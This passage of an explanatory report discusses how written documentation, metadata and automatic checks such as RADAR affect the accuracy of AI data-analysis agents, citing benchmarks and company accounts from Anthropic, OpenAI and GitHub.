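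*Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents' use of documentation more directly. It contains 178 datasets from government websites, with their descriptions and, for more than half of them, extra documents such as data dictionaries. Many of its 211 questions have several parts. The best system, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, got every part right for 39% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well.

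The researchers then sorted that best system's errors by cause.

| Cause of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Missing a condition that the question left unstated | 32.4% |
| Mishandling formats, such as dates or numbers stored as text | 23.2% |
| Choosing the wrong table despite the metadata | 4.3% |
| Misunderstanding a data dictionary or similar document | 3.9% |

Some datasets had a separate table for each year, with the year given only in the metadata. The agent sometimes ignored the metadata and answered a question about one year from another year's table. This mistake and misread data dictionaries together accounted for only about 8% of the errors.

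The unstated conditions caused four times as many mistakes. For example, a population table might have rows for men (500), women (520) and everyone (1,020). An agent that adds up the column gets 2,040, twice the real population. A note that the table includes totals might prevent this, though the row labels are already a strong hint. The breakdown covers one model from 2025, and newer models may make different mistakes.

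Agents can do this work almost as well as people. On one of the three benchmarks that Yan and colleagues used, their system scored 0.738 out of 1 with the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Luna, while human experts scored 0.768.

### The same agent with and without written context

The most direct way to measure the value of documentation is to ask an agent the same questions with and without it. One such comparison comes from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to answer employees' questions about the business. According to InfoQ (2026), Claude answered 21% of the questions correctly without "skills", which are written instructions about the company's data and how to analyse it. With skills, it answered more than 95% correctly.

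Many questions about data depend on how a term is defined. If a manager asks how many active users a product has, "active" might mean everyone who opened it this month or only those who used it this week. A model that isn't given the definition can write correct code for the wrong one. Anthropic warns that simply connecting Claude to a company's database can create "a false sense of precision".

Accounts of the test differ on what information Claude had before it was given skills. CS145's *Case Study 1.3*, from a course on big data, describes a model with no context. A newsletter by annujackson reports that Claude's accuracy stayed at 21% or below even after the company had checked that Claude had read all the available material. Both say that giving Claude the company's raw past database queries changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. So access to past queries helped little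 until somebody had organised them and written down which definitions applied.

The company used its own questions, data and scoring. If employees improved the skills until Claude passed the test, the 95% could overstate how well Claude does on new questions. The gain is so large that written context almost certainly helped, but another company should not expect the same figures.

Good results also require upkeep. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, attribute Anthropic's accuracy to an agreed set of definitions, the skill files and a set of test questions. CorralData's *Anthropic published the playbook for self-service analytics with Claude* reports that Anthropic's accuracy once fell from 95% to 65% within a month when the company relaxed its maintenance. CorralData sells analytics software and has an interest in making the work sound hard, but the claim fits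 the old complaint that documents go out of date. According to IT Brief Australia, Anthropic advises letting Claude draft the documentation and making a person responsible for each definition. That person should also catch some of the details that AI models invent when they describe datasets.

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* explains that a model with only the names and types of the columns picked the wrong tables. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* describes six layers of context that the company added:

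- how people have used each table
- descriptions by employees who know the data
- facts that an AI model works out from program code
- company documents and messages
- a memory of earlier conversations
- information that the agent looks up while it works

Several of these layers hold context that datasets usually lack. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six-layer context system to help employees navigate 600 petabytes*, the employees' descriptions include known limitations, and the company documents cover technical incidents and the official definitions of measures. The memory stores users' corrections so that later users can benefit from them.

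OpenAI's Codex updates the third layer every day by reading the code that produces important tables and recording where each table comes from and what one row represents (VentureBeat, *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*). This keeps part of the documentation up to date automatically.

OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with a question about how many people had used its image generator each day. The agent finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds with memory, but was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without it. This is a single example chosen by the company, and it concerns speed, not accuracy.

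GitHub, which hosts software projects, built an agent for the same reason. It writes in *How we built an internal data analytics agent* that employees had always struggled to choose the right data, level of detail and filter without an analyst's help. These companies have a reason to write all this down that many data producers lack, because their own employees use the data.

### Warnings, automatic checks and questions

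A short warning next to the affected number, like the nurse's comment on week 3, is harder to miss than a paragraph in a manual. Boyd suggests making datasheets shorter, adding an outline and highlighting the parts that everyone should read.

Agents may benefit from brevity too. When Hasegawa and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash many more rows of each table, its accuracy fell from 31% to 28%. A compact summary of each column raised it to 36%. But that experiment only varied how the data was described, and none of these studies compared a warning beside a number with the same warning in a separate document. The case for moving warnings next to the numbers therefore rests mostly on common sense. Producers would also have to choose their warnings carefully, because users may stop noticing them if every cell has one.

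Software can also apply the documentation for the user. Triedman and colleagues recommend tools that keep the description of the noise attached to the data through every step of an analysis. Someone who averaged ten days of Wikipedia views would then see the correct margin of 11 without having to know how to calculate it.

A stricter approach is to stop the analysis when something is wrong. Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR that compares each step an agent proposes with what it has already found in the data. If an agent tries to select the rows where the country is "United States", but a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the step and shows the agent the list. It also blocks the join of the two top-five rankings until the agent specifies how the rows match.

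RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, and left 24 tasks unanswered, compared with 84. When the researchers switched off the checks and repairs but kept the rest of the system, silent errors rose to 377, so these features account for much of the improvement. In one benchmark, RADAR was less accurate than DS-STAR on the easy tasks (81% compared with 86%) but more accurate on the hard ones (47% compared with 23%).

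The checks worked best on errors in combining or transforming tables, which fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers. Errors of scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% and made up more than half of the remaining silent errors. A program can detect a value that doesn't exist, but not that the agent chose 2019 when the user meant 2020, because both years are in the data.

Such checks would also miss the clinic's 0, because 0 is a valid number. If the clinic had marked the closure with a machine-readable code such as −9, a check could have caught it and stopped the program from averaging the column until the analyst had decided what to do about week 3.

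When the documentation has no answer, the agent can ask the user, but the agents in these benchmarks had nobody to ask. *DataSage* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a step for clarifying vague questions, in which an AI model rewrites the question to fit the data. That may settle which column to use, but it can also replace the user's meaning with a guess.

An agent analysing the clinic's table could instead ask whether the clinic had closed in week 3. If the user didn't know, the agent could report the average under each explanation and suggest phoning the clinic. Questions take people's time, so an agent should probably save them for cases like this one, where the answer would change the result and isn't in the files.
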